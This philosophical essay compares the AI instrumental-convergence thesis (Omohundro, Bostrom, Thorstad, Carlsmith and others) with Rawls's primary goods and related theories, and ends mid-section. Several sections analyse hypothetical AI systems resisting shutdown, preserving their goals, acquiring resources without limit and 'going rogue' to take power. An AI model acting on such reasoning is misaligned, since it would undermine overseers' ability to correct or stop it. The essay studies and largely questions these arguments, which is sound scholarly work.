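# Instrumental convergence compared with primary goods, power as a generalized medium, and resource dependence

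## Means that serve almost any end: the common idea

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue some of the same means. Researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) use it to argue that a sufficiently capable machine, almost whatever its goal, would have reason to stay in operation and gather resources. Thomas Hobbes had already based a definition of power on the underlying idea in 1651. In the twentieth century, the political philosopher John Rawls, the sociologist Talcott Parsons and a school of organization theorists each developed a theory of means that serve many different ends. AI researchers have since given the idea a mathematical form. How much they add to the older theories, and whether the mathematics is what they add, are open questions.

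### Ends, means and money

A final end is something an agent wants for its own sake. A means is something the agent wants because it leads to something else, and philosophers call its value instrumental. A general-purpose means is useful for a wide range of final ends, and money is the usual example. A pianist, a smuggler and a hospital administrator may have no final end in common. A piano stool helps only the pianist, but all three have a use for another thousand pounds, and a stranger can safely guess this without knowing anything about them.

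A person can want something as a final end, for its own sake, or as an instrumental one, for what it helps them achieve, and can want the same thing in both ways. A miser wants money for its own sake. Most people want to go on living for its own sake and also because there are things they mean to do. How general a means is also depends on the surroundings, since a castaway has nowhere to spend banknotes. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin imagines the limiting case, a magic button that immediately achieves one of the goals of whoever presses it. Every agent would have a reason to keep pressing it. No real means is that general, so the interesting claims are about means that serve almost any end, and much depends on which ends are left out.

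An agent can want a general-purpose means without any special liking for it. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work, gives the example of plane tickets. Everyone on an aeroplane has a ticket that they or someone else bought. They needed it to reach another city, and it would be silly to conclude that they enjoy buying tickets.

In chapter 10 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes defined a man's power as his "present means, to obtain some future apparent good". The word "some" leaves the end open, and "apparent" leaves the man himself to judge what is good. Hobbes counted bodily strength, prudence and eloquence as natural powers. He called riches, reputation and friends instrumental powers, which people acquire through natural ones or by luck and then use to acquire more. He included friends and servants because their strength adds to one's own. So from the start, the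 notion covered what other people will do for a person as well as what he can do or owns, though the two are rather different.

### The claim about machines

The AI version begins with the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

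Omohundro's running example is a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) explains that the robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so by the standard of its goal, almost any action that keeps it running is better than one that lets it be unplugged. The robot therefore has a reason to survive, even though nobody gave it survival as a goal. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) later extends the reasoning to computing power, and to money for chess books and tutors. Because the robot's goal is only about chess, nothing in it counts against breaking into computers or robbing banks.

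Omohundro bases the argument's generality on physics, not on anything specific to chess or machines. All computation and physical action use up space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work), so "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources," as Arbital quotes from the 2008 paper. A slide in *Minds Making Minds* (2011), from Self-Aware Systems, the company where Omohundro developed these ideas, includes the line "Nothing special about AI here" and applies the drives to humans, corporations, animals and political groups. The same slides list exceptions, including agents whose goal is to kill themselves or to destroy their own resources.

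In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, turned this idea into two theses. According to the first, the orthogonality thesis, an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A very intelligent machine could therefore have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach or calculating the decimals of pi. Bostrom allows small exceptions. Some minds are too simple to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also notes that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and doesn't imply that it is easy to give a machine whatever goal one likes. If the thesis is right, we can't conclude that a machine will be wise, kind or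 uninterested in possessions just because it is very clever.

Bostrom describes three ways to predict what a machine will do when its goal could be nearly anything. We might know what goal its designers succeeded in giving it, or know that it is a copy of a human mind and has inherited human motives. If we know neither, we can ask what would be useful whatever its goal is. Under his instrumental convergence thesis, there are several things that would make an agent more likely to reach its goal if it attained them, for many different final goals and in many different situations. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these things.

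He names five, each with qualifications that tend to drop out when other people repeat the list.

- **Self-preservation.** An agent whose goal reaches into the future can usually do more for that goal if it is still around. It has this reason even if it places no final value on its own survival.
- **Goal-content integrity**, which means keeping one's final goals as they are. An agent that loses its present goals will stop working for them. Bostrom thinks this is in a sense more basic than survival, because software can switch bodies or duplicate itself and so need not care about any one copy. But an agent might change its goals on purpose, for instance by coming to value the keeping of promises for its own sake so that others will trust it in a bargain.
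- **Cognitive enhancement.** Better reasoning and more information tend to produce better decisions. They also cost something, and an agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims about until it finds a rock, fixes itself there and digests part of its brain.
- **Technological perfection**, at its simplest a more efficient way of turning given inputs into outputs that the agent values. Here Bostrom concedes that the handloom weavers who opposed mechanized looms may have had good instrumental reasons. What counts as better technology depends on whose ends one has in view.
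- **Resource acquisition.** With mature technology, matter and free energy can serve almost any goal. Even an agent that wanted only 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check, and check again, that it had made 32, so long as this cost it nothing that it valued more. An agent without cheap means of expansion, or one with rivals of similar strength, may find that further acquisition does not pay.

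Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge like hunger. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want, but nobody thinks they have a drive to do so.

### The older theories, and who has noticed the likeness

Rawls asked what a just society should distribute among citizens who disagree about how to live. His answer was primary goods, which citizens are presumed to want whatever their plan of life. Parsons compared power to money, describing it as a symbolic medium that circulates through a society and lets people get things done by obliging others to act instead of paying them. Resource-dependence theory grew partly out of the sociologist Richard Emerson's work in the early 1960s. It starts from the idea that an organization needs things that other organizations control, and that they have power over it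 to the extent that it cannot get those things elsewhere.

The AI claim does not seem to have drawn on any of this work through citation. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro took his foundations from economics. He credited John von Neumann, and later Robert Aumann and others, with the theorem that an agent must act as if it maximized expected utility, a weighted average of how desirable the possible outcomes are, or else be open to exploitation. Bostrom's older sources are philosophical and bear on the orthogonality thesis. He discusses David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act without a desire, points to recent defences of it by Michael Smith, David Lewis and Neil Sinhababu, and borrows Derek Parfit's case of a man who does not care what happens to him on any future Tuesday. For the convergence thesis, his main predecessor is Omohundro. He cites nothing by Hobbes, Rawls or Parsons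 and no work on resource dependence. He explains some human hoarding by "conspicuous consumption" without mentioning Thorstein Veblen, the economist who coined the phrase. These omissions are weak evidence about where the convergence thesis came from and no evidence about whether it is new.

Sharadin has since drawn the philosophical side of this connection in print. Before disputing Bostrom's argument, he compares it with five earlier ones that also conclude that everyone has reason to do certain things, without assuming anything particular about their goals. On one common reading of Immanuel Kant, beings with limited bodies and minds will sometimes need help whatever their goals, so they have reason to want a world in which people help one another. Rawls's citizens have reason to secure primary goods, and therefore to agree on principles for sharing them. Christine Korsgaard argues that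 anyone with goals has reason to value the capacity to have them, and she tries to derive a commitment to morality from that. Mark Schroeder holds that all reasons for action depend on what the agent wants, and he accounts for moral reasons by suggesting that some actions promote nearly any want. Epistemic instrumentalists, who think that reasons for belief also depend on what serves our goals, say that believing what the evidence supports helps with almost any project.

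All five conclusions are welcome: help others, cooperate, respect humanity, be moral, follow the evidence. Bostrom, by contrast, concludes that a machine may have reason to seize everything within reach. Sharadin explains the difference on Bostrom's behalf: the optimists assumed, without saying so, that agents have goals like those of human beings, and their reassuring conclusions no longer follow once agents can have any goal.

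That is probably only half of the explanation. The Kantian argument depends on agents being weak enough to need each other, which has little to do with their goals. A human being who could do everything alone would have no such reason to want a helpful world, however ordinary his goals. Bostrom's example of a machine calculating pi supports this. The machine serves human interests as long as this is the best way to get more digits, and turns against people once it expects more digits without them. Its situation changes while its goal stays the same. So the agent's strength relative to its neighbours may explain as much of the gap between the hopeful and gloomy versions as the strangeness of its goal does.

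### Four questions

The theories differ on four questions, and the first is whose ends count. Rawls means the citizens of a society, with the life plans that human beings actually form. Bostrom means the goals of any possible agent, even one that wants to count grains of sand. The wider range makes the claim stronger, but it also makes "most goals" harder to define, because nobody can survey all possible goals. Arbital half-seriously suggests treating short computer programs as goals and calling a strategy convergent if it looks best for at least 90 per cent of them, an admittedly arbitrary threshold.

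The means also differ in kind. Omohundro's matter and energy would be useful to an agent alone in the universe, but Parsons's power would not, because it consists in other people's readiness to comply. Money would be useless to that agent too. Two of Bostrom's five items, continuing to exist and keeping one's goals, are conditions of the agent itself, and no one can distribute them in fair shares as a government might distribute income.

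A third question is what role, if any, other agents play in the theory. Resource-dependence theory starts with them, because without them there is no dependence to study. The AI version tends to introduce them late. Omohundro notes that when others hold resources, a system will have reason to get those resources "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder", a list that groups together very different relations between the parties. Bostrom's boldest claim about unlimited acquisition concerns a singleton, his term for an agent with no serious rivals. Where there may be rivals, he says, strategic considerations complicate matters in ways that "we do not currently fully comprehend". Several of the exceptions to his list also involve other agents, namely the partner in a bargain, the expert adviser, and the competitor who got there first.

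Finally, the theories differ in purpose. Rawls uses primary goods to justify a way of arranging society, while Parsons and the resource-dependence theorists want to explain how societies and organizations behave. Bostrom uses convergence to predict the behavior of machines that do not yet exist, though not everyone who accepts the idea reads it as a prediction. According to Arbital, a convergence claim describes the whole space of possible agents, most of which would gather resources unless someone deliberately designed them not to. Arbital denies that it is a moral claim or a forecast of what any laboratory will build. Bostrom's wording commits him to a stronger claim, because he moves from what would be useful to many agents to what many intelligent agents are likely to do.

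## The argument for instrumental convergence, premise by premise

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad separately names the two claims that Bostrom joins with the word "implying". Goal Realization is the claim that several things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. The conclusion that machines threaten humanity also requires Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that these agents would pursue those things so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose its power permanently and disastrously.

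Thorstad uses himself as an example. Money would help with many of his goals, and he hopes his employer will keep paying him. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit are therefore both true of him and money, up to a point well short of robbery. Hardly anyone seeks control over all of humanity, and he doubts that this is only because they expect to fail, since most people find the prospect of ruling the world rather unappealing.

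The example works because he has several goals at once. Goal Realization applies to each goal separately, but an agent acts on all its goals together, and a means to one can damage another. A machine whose only goal was to calculate pi would have no scruples to weigh against the money. The orthogonality thesis implies that such a machine is possible, but we can't infer from it how many real machines will be like that.

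The usual way to fill this gap is to argue that developers will build many machines with the wrong goals. This already happens on a small scale. One agent trained to open chests with keys came to collect keys as a goal in itself, and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad accepts that such errors will happen and that some will go unnoticed. But a machine that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea also has the wrong goals, and it is not dangerous. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires machines that give very little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or that value something else so much that a feasible amount of it would outweigh that harm. He finds no existing example that comes close, and he expects the goals of systems trained on most of human knowledge to be less badly wrong than those of simple systems. He also reports asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI language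 model, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because recognizing that someone else's plan is bad is a different task from choosing a plan. Even without this evidence, though, the burden of proof is on those who assert Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis, but he also thinks that two more substantial premises are needed to conclude that catastrophe would follow. One is that the makers of a new machine couldn't be very confident, before releasing it, that they had trained the unwanted tendency out of it. The other is that a machine with superhuman abilities and a use for power would be catastrophic for humanity, through the power it gained, the goal it then achieved or the methods it used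 along the way. Tarsney defends neither premise, and he is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

### Self-preservation

Tarsney repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument for self-preservation: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Bostrom limits the point to agents whose goals concern the future, and claims only that they would care about survival "to some degree" and under a fairly wide range of conditions. If an agent's goal will be complete by tonight, the argument gives it no reason to survive until tomorrow.

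In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad examines the argument from instrumental convergence to machines that resist shutdown. It holds that self-preservation would help with a wide range of goals, so agents with those goals are likely to pursue it and therefore likely to avoid being shut down. He thinks the argument needs strengthening in two places. One is the opening premise, which has to cover an agent's whole set of goals. For example, a machine might have two goals, delivering coffee and respecting people's wishes. If someone asks it to shut down, staying on serves the first goal but conflicts with the second, and we can't tell what the machine will do without knowing how much each goal weighs.

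The conclusion also has to cover situations in which the machine, left running, would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something as final). These situations are not a representative sample, because a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals a machine might have. A machine whose goal is to sell tea needs customers, so if it understood that it was about to wipe them out, it would serve its goal better by letting someone stop it. Bostrom's example of a machine that calculates pi has no such reason to let itself be stopped, so the argument depends on machines having goals more like calculating pi than selling tea.

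Omohundro had listed agents that want to be destroyed as exceptions, but Thorstad describes a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that applies to them and to other agents alike. In it, a machine with an off button can leave the button alone, make it less likely that anyone will press it, or try to press the button itself. Thornley makes six assumptions, including that the machine's preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) and that it cares only about what happens next, not about having tampered with the button. It follows that the machine will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the future it expects with the button unpressed, and will reliably press the button if it has the opposite preference. Its reason to survive therefore depends on which of the two futures it prefers.

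An agent like this could still have a use for other general-purpose means. For example, if it wanted to stay off for good, it would have a reason to make sure nobody could turn it on again, and that might take resources.

A more ordinary case is an agent whose goal others will carry out anyway. A machine might keep a city's water clean while an equally good machine with the same goal stands by. If the first machine stops, the water stays clean, so by the standard of its own goal its survival is worth almost nothing. An agent's instrumental reason to survive is only as strong as the difference its own survival would make to its goal. Bostrom allows for this when he suggests that, for software able to copy itself, the continuity of the goal might be a key part of what survival means. The first machine could therefore accept replacement by the second while resisting replacement by a machine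 with some other goal. It would also have a reason to protect the second machine.

### Resource acquisition

People gather resources well beyond what they need to live, partly for status and influence. Bostrom argues that a machine without these social motives need not stop once it has enough computing power to run its own mind. One of his two reasons is that a machine with mature technology could turn extra resources into faster computers, backup systems or defences, and these projects could easily use up more than a planet.

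The other reason is that resources would become easy to acquire. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself, so one successful launch could in time settle much of the universe, provided nobody else lives there. Even small gains would then be worth the effort. Bostrom imagines a machine that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could still turn distant matter into computers that work out how best to use the planet and into ever-stronger defences around it. The returns would fall steeply, but so would the effort needed to obtain them. Discounting the future at a constant rate wouldn't remove the incentive either. A probe launched in a hundred million years would have a tiny present value, but the resources needed to launch it would be discounted correspondingly.

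These reasons are strongest for a singleton with cheap, mature technology. Bostrom adds that even a singleton might forgo some technologies because its final values ruled them out or because they might threaten its internal stability.

It is harder to argue that an agent will acquire resources when its task is small and soon finished. Bostrom's agent, whose task is to make 32 paperclips, gains less from each successive check of its work, and it keeps checking only while no alternative has a higher expected utility.

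The example depends heavily on that condition. The agent must care only about the paperclips and see no downside to checking. If it also has a slight wish to save electricity, or to leave other people's property alone, it will stop once the gain from the next check is worth less to it than that wish. The example is good evidence that a modest goal doesn't guarantee modest behavior, but we can't infer much from it about how agents with modest goals usually behave.

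### What it is to promote a goal

Sharadin's objection is more basic. Most philosophers accept that you have an instrumental reason to do something if it promotes one of your goals. On that view, Bostrom's alarming conclusion requires that acting to acquire extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. Sharadin thinks we can't judge this claim, even though it sounds obvious, until someone says what promoting a goal is, and he argues that neither of the two main kinds of account of promotion supports it.

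On probabilistic accounts, you promote a goal by making it more probable that you will achieve it. Opening an umbrella in the rain promotes your goal of staying dry. These accounts must say what the probability is compared with, and Sharadin shows that the natural answers fail, using the example of an academic called Artie. Suppose the comparison is with doing nothing, and Artie will get a certain job only if he does nothing. Doing nothing guarantees him the job, but it can't make the job more probable than doing nothing does, so on this account it doesn't promote his goal.

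Comparing the probability after an action with the probability just before it also fails. Suppose Artie now wants tenure. His chance is 95 per cent if he publishes regularly, 75 per cent if he publishes sporadically and 0.1 per cent if he never publishes. Because he is conscientious and will probably publish regularly, his chance before he decides is about 91 per cent. Publishing sporadically would lower it to 75 per cent, so the account implies that publishing sporadically works against his getting tenure, even though it gives him a far better chance than never publishing.

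The remedy, from earlier work by Sharadin and the philosopher Finnur Dellsén, is to treat promotion as contrastive, meaning that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative. Publishing sporadically promotes Artie's goal compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. Reasons become contrastive too, which can make alarming claims less worrying. A man called Brett is more likely to get almost anything he wants if he cooks and eats people than if he eats poison. So he has a reason to eat people rather than poison, but others don't need to avoid him unless those are likely to be his only options.

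Sharadin applies this to resources. Almost any agent does better by trying to acquire extreme amounts than by trying to acquire none. This is harmless because a machine will rarely face only those two options, and we could make sure of that by guaranteeing it a basic income. It would be alarming if almost any agent did better by seeking extreme rather than moderate amounts, but many goals give an agent no reason to do so. Someone who wants a one-dollar stick of gum is no more likely to get it with a million dollars than with one. Someone whose goal is to belong to the middle class would defeat it by becoming very rich.

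On the fit-based account, an action promotes a goal by making the world match the goal more closely. If Sia wants to count every grain of sand on a beach, each grain she counts does this. Sharadin argues that acquiring a stockpile of energy does not, because it doesn't add to the count, and that the same is true for any goal that doesn't itself include having resources.

If this argument worked, it would rule out nearly all means, including the plane tickets in Arbital's example. Holding a ticket to Rome doesn't make the world more like one where you are in Rome. To explain why buying the ticket promotes your goal, we have to look ahead to the journey, and then we should also look ahead to the counting that Sia could do with her energy. Sharadin anticipates a reply like this and grants that resources might make a complete count more likely, but says that this brings back probability and,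 with it, the need for a contrast. Sharadin and Dellsén's *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit* had already combined fit with probability, measuring promotion by a weighted sum of how well the world fits the goal across all possible outcomes. The fit-based account therefore adds little to the objection, which depends on the contrast.

The contrastive objection is much better, though the gum is not a perfect example. A millionaire could pay a shopkeeper to reopen after hours, so the money probably does slightly raise the chance of getting gum, and Bostrom's paperclip agent keeps checking only because of gains that small. Seeking a million dollars is a bad way to get a stick of gum because it takes so much time and trouble. Sharadin makes a similar point about open-ended goals such as calculating pi, which always have a use for more resources. Vast resources may help with such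 a goal, but pursuing them is difficult and can fail disastrously, so an agent may do better by seeking less. This is persuasive for an agent with rivals and limited technology. It has much less force against a singleton whose probes copy themselves, because the pursuit then takes little effort and is fairly safe. Sharadin's remaining reply is that nobody has shown that most possible goals are open-ended.

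Tarsney doesn't need an account of promotion. He assumes that an agent compares its options and picks one with the highest expected utility, so the comparison is already part of his argument. This answers the complaint that the argument lacks a definition of promotion, but not the underlying worry that what an agent does still depends on its alternatives and on how much better one is than another. Sharadin himself suspects that any dangerous convergent reasons are very weak. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats the human power to override a machine as a disadvantage to the machine whatever its goal, concedes that we can't yet predict behavior from an incentive if we know its direction but not its size.

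### What the agent could lose

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose formulation of the power-seeking argument Thorstad targets, thinks that people, including himself in his 2021 report, too often leave instrumental convergence vague. In the second essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he asks when an AI would "go rogue", meaning that it seeks power in ways its makers did not intend and would object to. Some of his conditions concern the kind of agent the AI is. It must make and carry out plans, and going rogue must be among the plans it considers. It must also care about some outcome far enough ahead for power to be useful. An AI with ten minutes to finish a piece of code might benefit from hacking into more computers, but it may not have time.

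Even an agent like this will go rogue only if it judges that doing so is better than its best alternative. Carlsmith breaks that judgement down into how satisfied the agent is with the alternative, how much it wants what it would gain, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad a failed attempt would be. His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would have to lie and steal, and then live abroad under another name.

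Some invented numbers show how these factors interact. Suppose that keeping her job is worth 10 to her, that the money is worth 40 even in exile, that her dislike of lying and stealing takes off 15, and that failure is worth minus 60. An even chance of 25 or minus 60 averages minus 17.5, so she stays in her job. If she simply goes by the average, she will steal only when her chance of success is above about 82 per cent. If her dislike of stealing took off 35 instead of 15, success would be worth only 5 to her, and she wouldn't steal even if she were certain to succeed. That is Thorstad's position in front of the bank, since he stipulates that he would get away with it and has only his scruples to stop him. In every version, the money would be useful to her. (Carlsmith doesn't assume that an AI would calculate averages like this, only that it gives more weight to likelier outcomes.)

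This also helps to explain why the classic argument can seem so compelling. Carlsmith points out that much of the early literature imagined a machine able to take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Such a machine won't fail, so it can ignore what would happen if it did. Its scruples also matter less, because with so many routes available it can probably find one that they allow. It only needs to value having taken over slightly more than its best alternative, and even a weak form of instrumental convergence can supply that preference. Tarsney reaches a compatible result formally, finding that convergence is more informative about what agents will do if they have a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

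Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent machine would be in that position, especially if AI improves very fast, but he doesn't think it is obvious. By then there would be many slightly weaker AI systems, and the machine's developers might already have used some of them to improve the security around it.

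## Rawls's primary goods

In Rawls's theory of justice, the people choosing principles don't know their own goals. They want general-purpose means because they can't tell which particular means they will need. Bostrom's argument differs in that the machine's goal is unknown only to the people trying to predict what it will do.

### Choosing without knowing one's ends

Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised edition 1999), imagines people, whom he calls the parties, choosing the principles that will govern the main institutions of their society. They choose from behind a veil of ignorance, in a situation he calls the original position. They know general facts about economics, psychology and social life, but not their own class, talents, generation or conception of the good, meaning the aims and attachments that they think make a life worth living. Nobody can tell which principles would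 favour him, so nobody has a basis for holding out for a better deal, and whatever convinces one party will convince them all. Rawls wanted to rule out bargaining because he thought terms reflecting people's power to threaten one another would not be just.

Behind the veil of ignorance, someone who doesn't know what he wants from life seems to have no way of preferring one set of principles to another, and he might agree to something that later ruins his plans. Rawls therefore supposes that the parties want primary goods, which are normally useful whatever a person's plan of life. Each party can then compare principles by how much of these goods he would get under them, even though he doesn't know what he will use the goods for.

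The goods also provide a way to compare people's shares. Rawls argues that the parties would choose two principles. One gives everyone the same basic liberties. The other requires fair equality of opportunity and allows inequalities of income and wealth only if they benefit the people who have least, a condition he calls the difference principle. To apply it, we need to know who has least and whether a given change would help them, and Rawls answers both questions with an index of the primary goods that people in each position can expect. Suppose that one economic system gives everybody an index of 10, another gives the worst-off group 12 and the best-off 30, and another gives them 9 and 60. The difference principle selects the system in which the worst-off have 12, and we never have to add up the totals. (How to combine several goods into one index is a problem in its own right.)

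Rawls compares people by the primary goods they have, regardless of what they do with them or how much satisfaction they get from them. Satisfaction might seem a better measure, since it is what the goods are for. Rawls replies that people can agree publicly on a measure based on things like income and liberty, but not on how to measure happiness, still less on whose plan of life is worth more.

### The list and the argument for it

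Rawls divides primary goods into social and natural ones. In the first edition of *A Theory of Justice*, the social primary goods were rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, income and wealth, and self-respect, which he thought was perhaps the most important primary good. Society's main institutions distribute these more or less directly. The natural primary goods include health, vigour, intelligence and imagination. Institutions can influence these but can't distribute them directly.

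In a late restatement of the theory, Rawls listed five kinds of social primary good:

- the basic rights and liberties, such as freedom of thought and liberty of conscience
- freedom of movement and free choice of occupation, against a background of varied opportunities
- the powers and prerogatives of offices and positions of responsibility
- income and wealth, which he describes as all-purpose means with an exchange value
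- the social bases of self-respect

The 1999 revised edition dropped the word "powers" from its short list of primary goods. The restatement includes power again, but only as the authority that goes with a position. It lists the social bases of self-respect rather than self-respect itself because a society can't distribute an attitude. A society can give all its citizens equal rights and make this publicly known, which Rawls thinks normally supports their sense of their own worth.

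To explain why primary goods are useful whatever a person's plan, Rawls starts from an account of goodness that he calls the thin theory. He keeps it thin because he will use it to argue for principles of justice, so it can't assume any such principles. On this account, what is good for someone is what it is rational for her to want, given her circumstances and her plan of life, provided that the plan is itself rational. A rational plan satisfies certain principles of rational choice, and it is the one she would choose from all the plans that satisfy them, after careful thought and with full knowledge of the relevant facts.

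Rawls starts from modest principles of rational choice. People should use the most effective means to their ends. If two plans would achieve the same aims, they should choose the one more likely to succeed. If one plan achieves everything another does and something more, they should choose the more inclusive plan. In Rawls's example, a traveler who can do everything in Paris that they wanted to do in Rome, and other things besides, should go to Paris. People who may later want one of several things but don't yet know which should, other things equal, keep them all possible. From the principles of effective means and inclusiveness, Rawls concludes that it is rational, other things equal, to prefer greater means for realizing one's aims.

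This argument gives a reason to want more means, but it doesn't establish which means belong on the list. Rawls says it seems evident that liberties, opportunities, income and wealth do. Omohundro could fill the equivalent gap in his own argument with physics, because every action uses some matter and energy. No comparably general fact shows that every plan of life needs freedom of speech, and a woman who plans to spend her life in a silent religious order may have very little use for it.

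### From what people want to what citizens need

In the first edition of *A Theory of Justice*, the claim about primary goods reads like a claim of fact. Rawls wrote that people's plans have different final ends, but that all of them require certain primary goods to carry out. That claim is open to counterexamples. If someone's rational plan goes no better with more money, then money does not fully fit Rawls's description of a primary good.

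In the preface to the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls calls his original account of primary goods one of the book's two serious weaknesses. He had left it unclear whether something counts as a primary good only because of natural facts about human psychology or also because of a moral ideal of the person. He elsewhere credited Michael Teitelman with first raising this difficulty. Rawls decided that the moral ideal also matters and began revising the text accordingly in 1975, for the German translation. His 1982 essay *Social Unity and Primary Goods* explains more fully how primary goods are connected with a particular conception of the person.

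On that conception, citizens have two moral powers. The first is a capacity for a sense of justice, which lets them understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The second is a capacity for a conception of the good, which lets them form, revise and rationally pursue one. They have a higher-order interest in developing and exercising both powers, and primary goods are what they need to do so as free and equal members of society over a complete life. The change shows in small changes of wording. In 1971, Rawls proposed to compare people's situations by things he assumed they all prefer more of. In the revised edition, he changed this to things they all normally need.

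A juror needs to hear the evidence because of his role and its purpose, even if he is bored and would rather be at home. Similarly, an ascetic who wants no money is not a counterexample to Rawls's later claim about primary goods. To form and revise a view of how to live, he still needs some command over resources and the liberty to use them or give them away.

The later list still depends partly on facts about how people grow up, what they can do and how they depend on one another, because these affect what citizens need. But the facts yield a list only when combined with an ideal of citizenship, so someone who rejects the ideal can reject the list without being wrong about human psychology. Rawls made this explicit in his restatement, where he considered surveying the moral and religious doctrines people hold and listing what their followers would need on average, and decided against it.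 The mathematical version of the AI claim roughly resembles the approach he rejected, since it averages over goals.

Only the earlier version of primary goods resembles instrumental convergence. The later version doesn't imply that anybody will pursue primary goods, or even want them. To extend it to machines, we would first have to argue that they are citizens, because having goals would not be enough. Sharadin, in comparing Rawls with Bostrom, combines parts of both versions by describing the goods as what a rational and reasonable person exercising the second moral power would want.

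### Ascetics and socialists

Even in the first version, Rawls considered ascetics. He says that once the veil of ignorance lifts, some people may find that they don't want a larger share, for religious or other reasons. The parties can still assume that they will want one, because nobody has to accept more than he wishes. A monk can give away his income, but a man with expensive projects can't use income he was never entitled to.

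Two critics raised a more fundamental objection in 1973. Thomas Nagel, in *Rawls on Justice*, argued that primary goods are not equally valuable for all conceptions of the good. They suit people who want to pursue their own aims independently, but are much less useful to people who believe a good life is possible only in a particular kind of society, such as one that works together to develop the higher human capacities or one with certain economic relations. Adina Schwartz, in *Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods*, gave the example of a socialist who finds his good in fulfilling work, wants only modest wealth, and would regard life in a society devoted to gaining more wealth as bad for him.

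The socialist is harder to answer than the monk. He can't get what he wants just by turning down his own share, because he needs other people to live differently too. A party who thought he might turn out to be this socialist would have a reason to avoid principles that encourage the pursuit of wealth. If we stipulate that the parties simply want more primary goods, we exclude that reason from their deliberation.

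Rawls replied in *Fairness to Goodness* (1975) that by wealth he meant legal command over things that people can exchange to meet their needs, and that associations can hold it as well as individuals. A commune also needs wealth in this sense, such as land, tools and food. He also insisted that the parties' wish for more is part of a device for choosing principles, and doesn't imply that people in a just society will be acquisitive. Rawls doesn't assume capitalism either. Private ownership of the means of production is not among his basic liberties, and he leaves open whether a liberal form of socialism would realize his principles best.

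Rawls never claimed that every way of life would do equally well. In the 1975 reply he wrote that if a conception of the good can't last and win followers where people have equal freedom, we should ask whether its passing is any great loss. He was gentler in *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* (1988), where he again tried to dispel the impression that his theory is arbitrarily biased towards individualism, and accepted that no society has room for every way of life and that some of the losses are real. By the time of the restatement, he held that primary goods have to be fair to free and equal citizens, and said he was not trying to strike a fair balance between their conceptions of the good.

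That answer depends on the change in the argument for the list. If primary goods are what citizens need to form, revise and pursue some conception of the good, the socialist needs them as much as anyone does. He would be a counterexample if they were simply what everyone wants, however unusual he is. The argument from need is a much better defence, but Nagel could fairly say that it concedes his main point, that the theory contained a liberal ideal of the person from the beginning.

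Bostrom's claim faces a version of the same objection. Extra resources would help some machines' goals much more than others. Every goal that they serve badly is an exception to his generalization, even though the machines suffer no injustice. Rawls can appeal to an ideal of citizenship to explain why the ascetic's wishes don't count against his list, but Bostrom has no similar way to explain away a machine that has no use for more energy.

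### What people can do with their share

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen raised a different objection in *Equality of What?* (1980). People vary in what they can do with the same goods, depending on their health, climate, working conditions and body size. Suppose two people have the same rights and the same £400 a week, but one uses a wheelchair and has to spend £150 of it on getting about. They are equal on Rawls's index, although the wheelchair user can do far less with what she has. Sen thought Rawls was wrong to stop at the goods themselves, and proposed comparing basic capabilities, which are things people are able to do, such as moving around, meeting their nutritional needs and taking part in the life of the community.

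Rawls had set these cases aside. He assumes that everyone's physical needs and mental capacities fall within a normal range, because he takes the first problem of justice to be about people who play a full part in society, and because he worries that harder cases will distract us by arousing pity and anxiety. In later replies to Sen he said that primary goods do take account of capabilities, since he had chosen them with the two moral powers in mind. The index still works for citizens who have these powers to the minimum degree that cooperation requires, even if they differ in other ways. Legislators can deal with illness and accidents once they know how common these are and what treatment costs. This is a reasonable answer for someone who is ill for part of her life, but Sen's objection stands for someone with a severe lifelong disability.

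His objection counts against using primary goods to compare people's shares, but hardly against the idea that parties who don't know their ends would want more of these goods. It gives the woman in the wheelchair no reason to want less money, and if anything she needs more. The objection mostly doesn't apply to the AI argument, which isn't used to compare AI systems' shares. That argument does require that an agent can turn what it acquires into something it values, which is one reason Bostrom ties his claim about matter and energy to mature technology.

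### Rawls's list beside Bostrom's

The two lists overlap less than their common idea would suggest.

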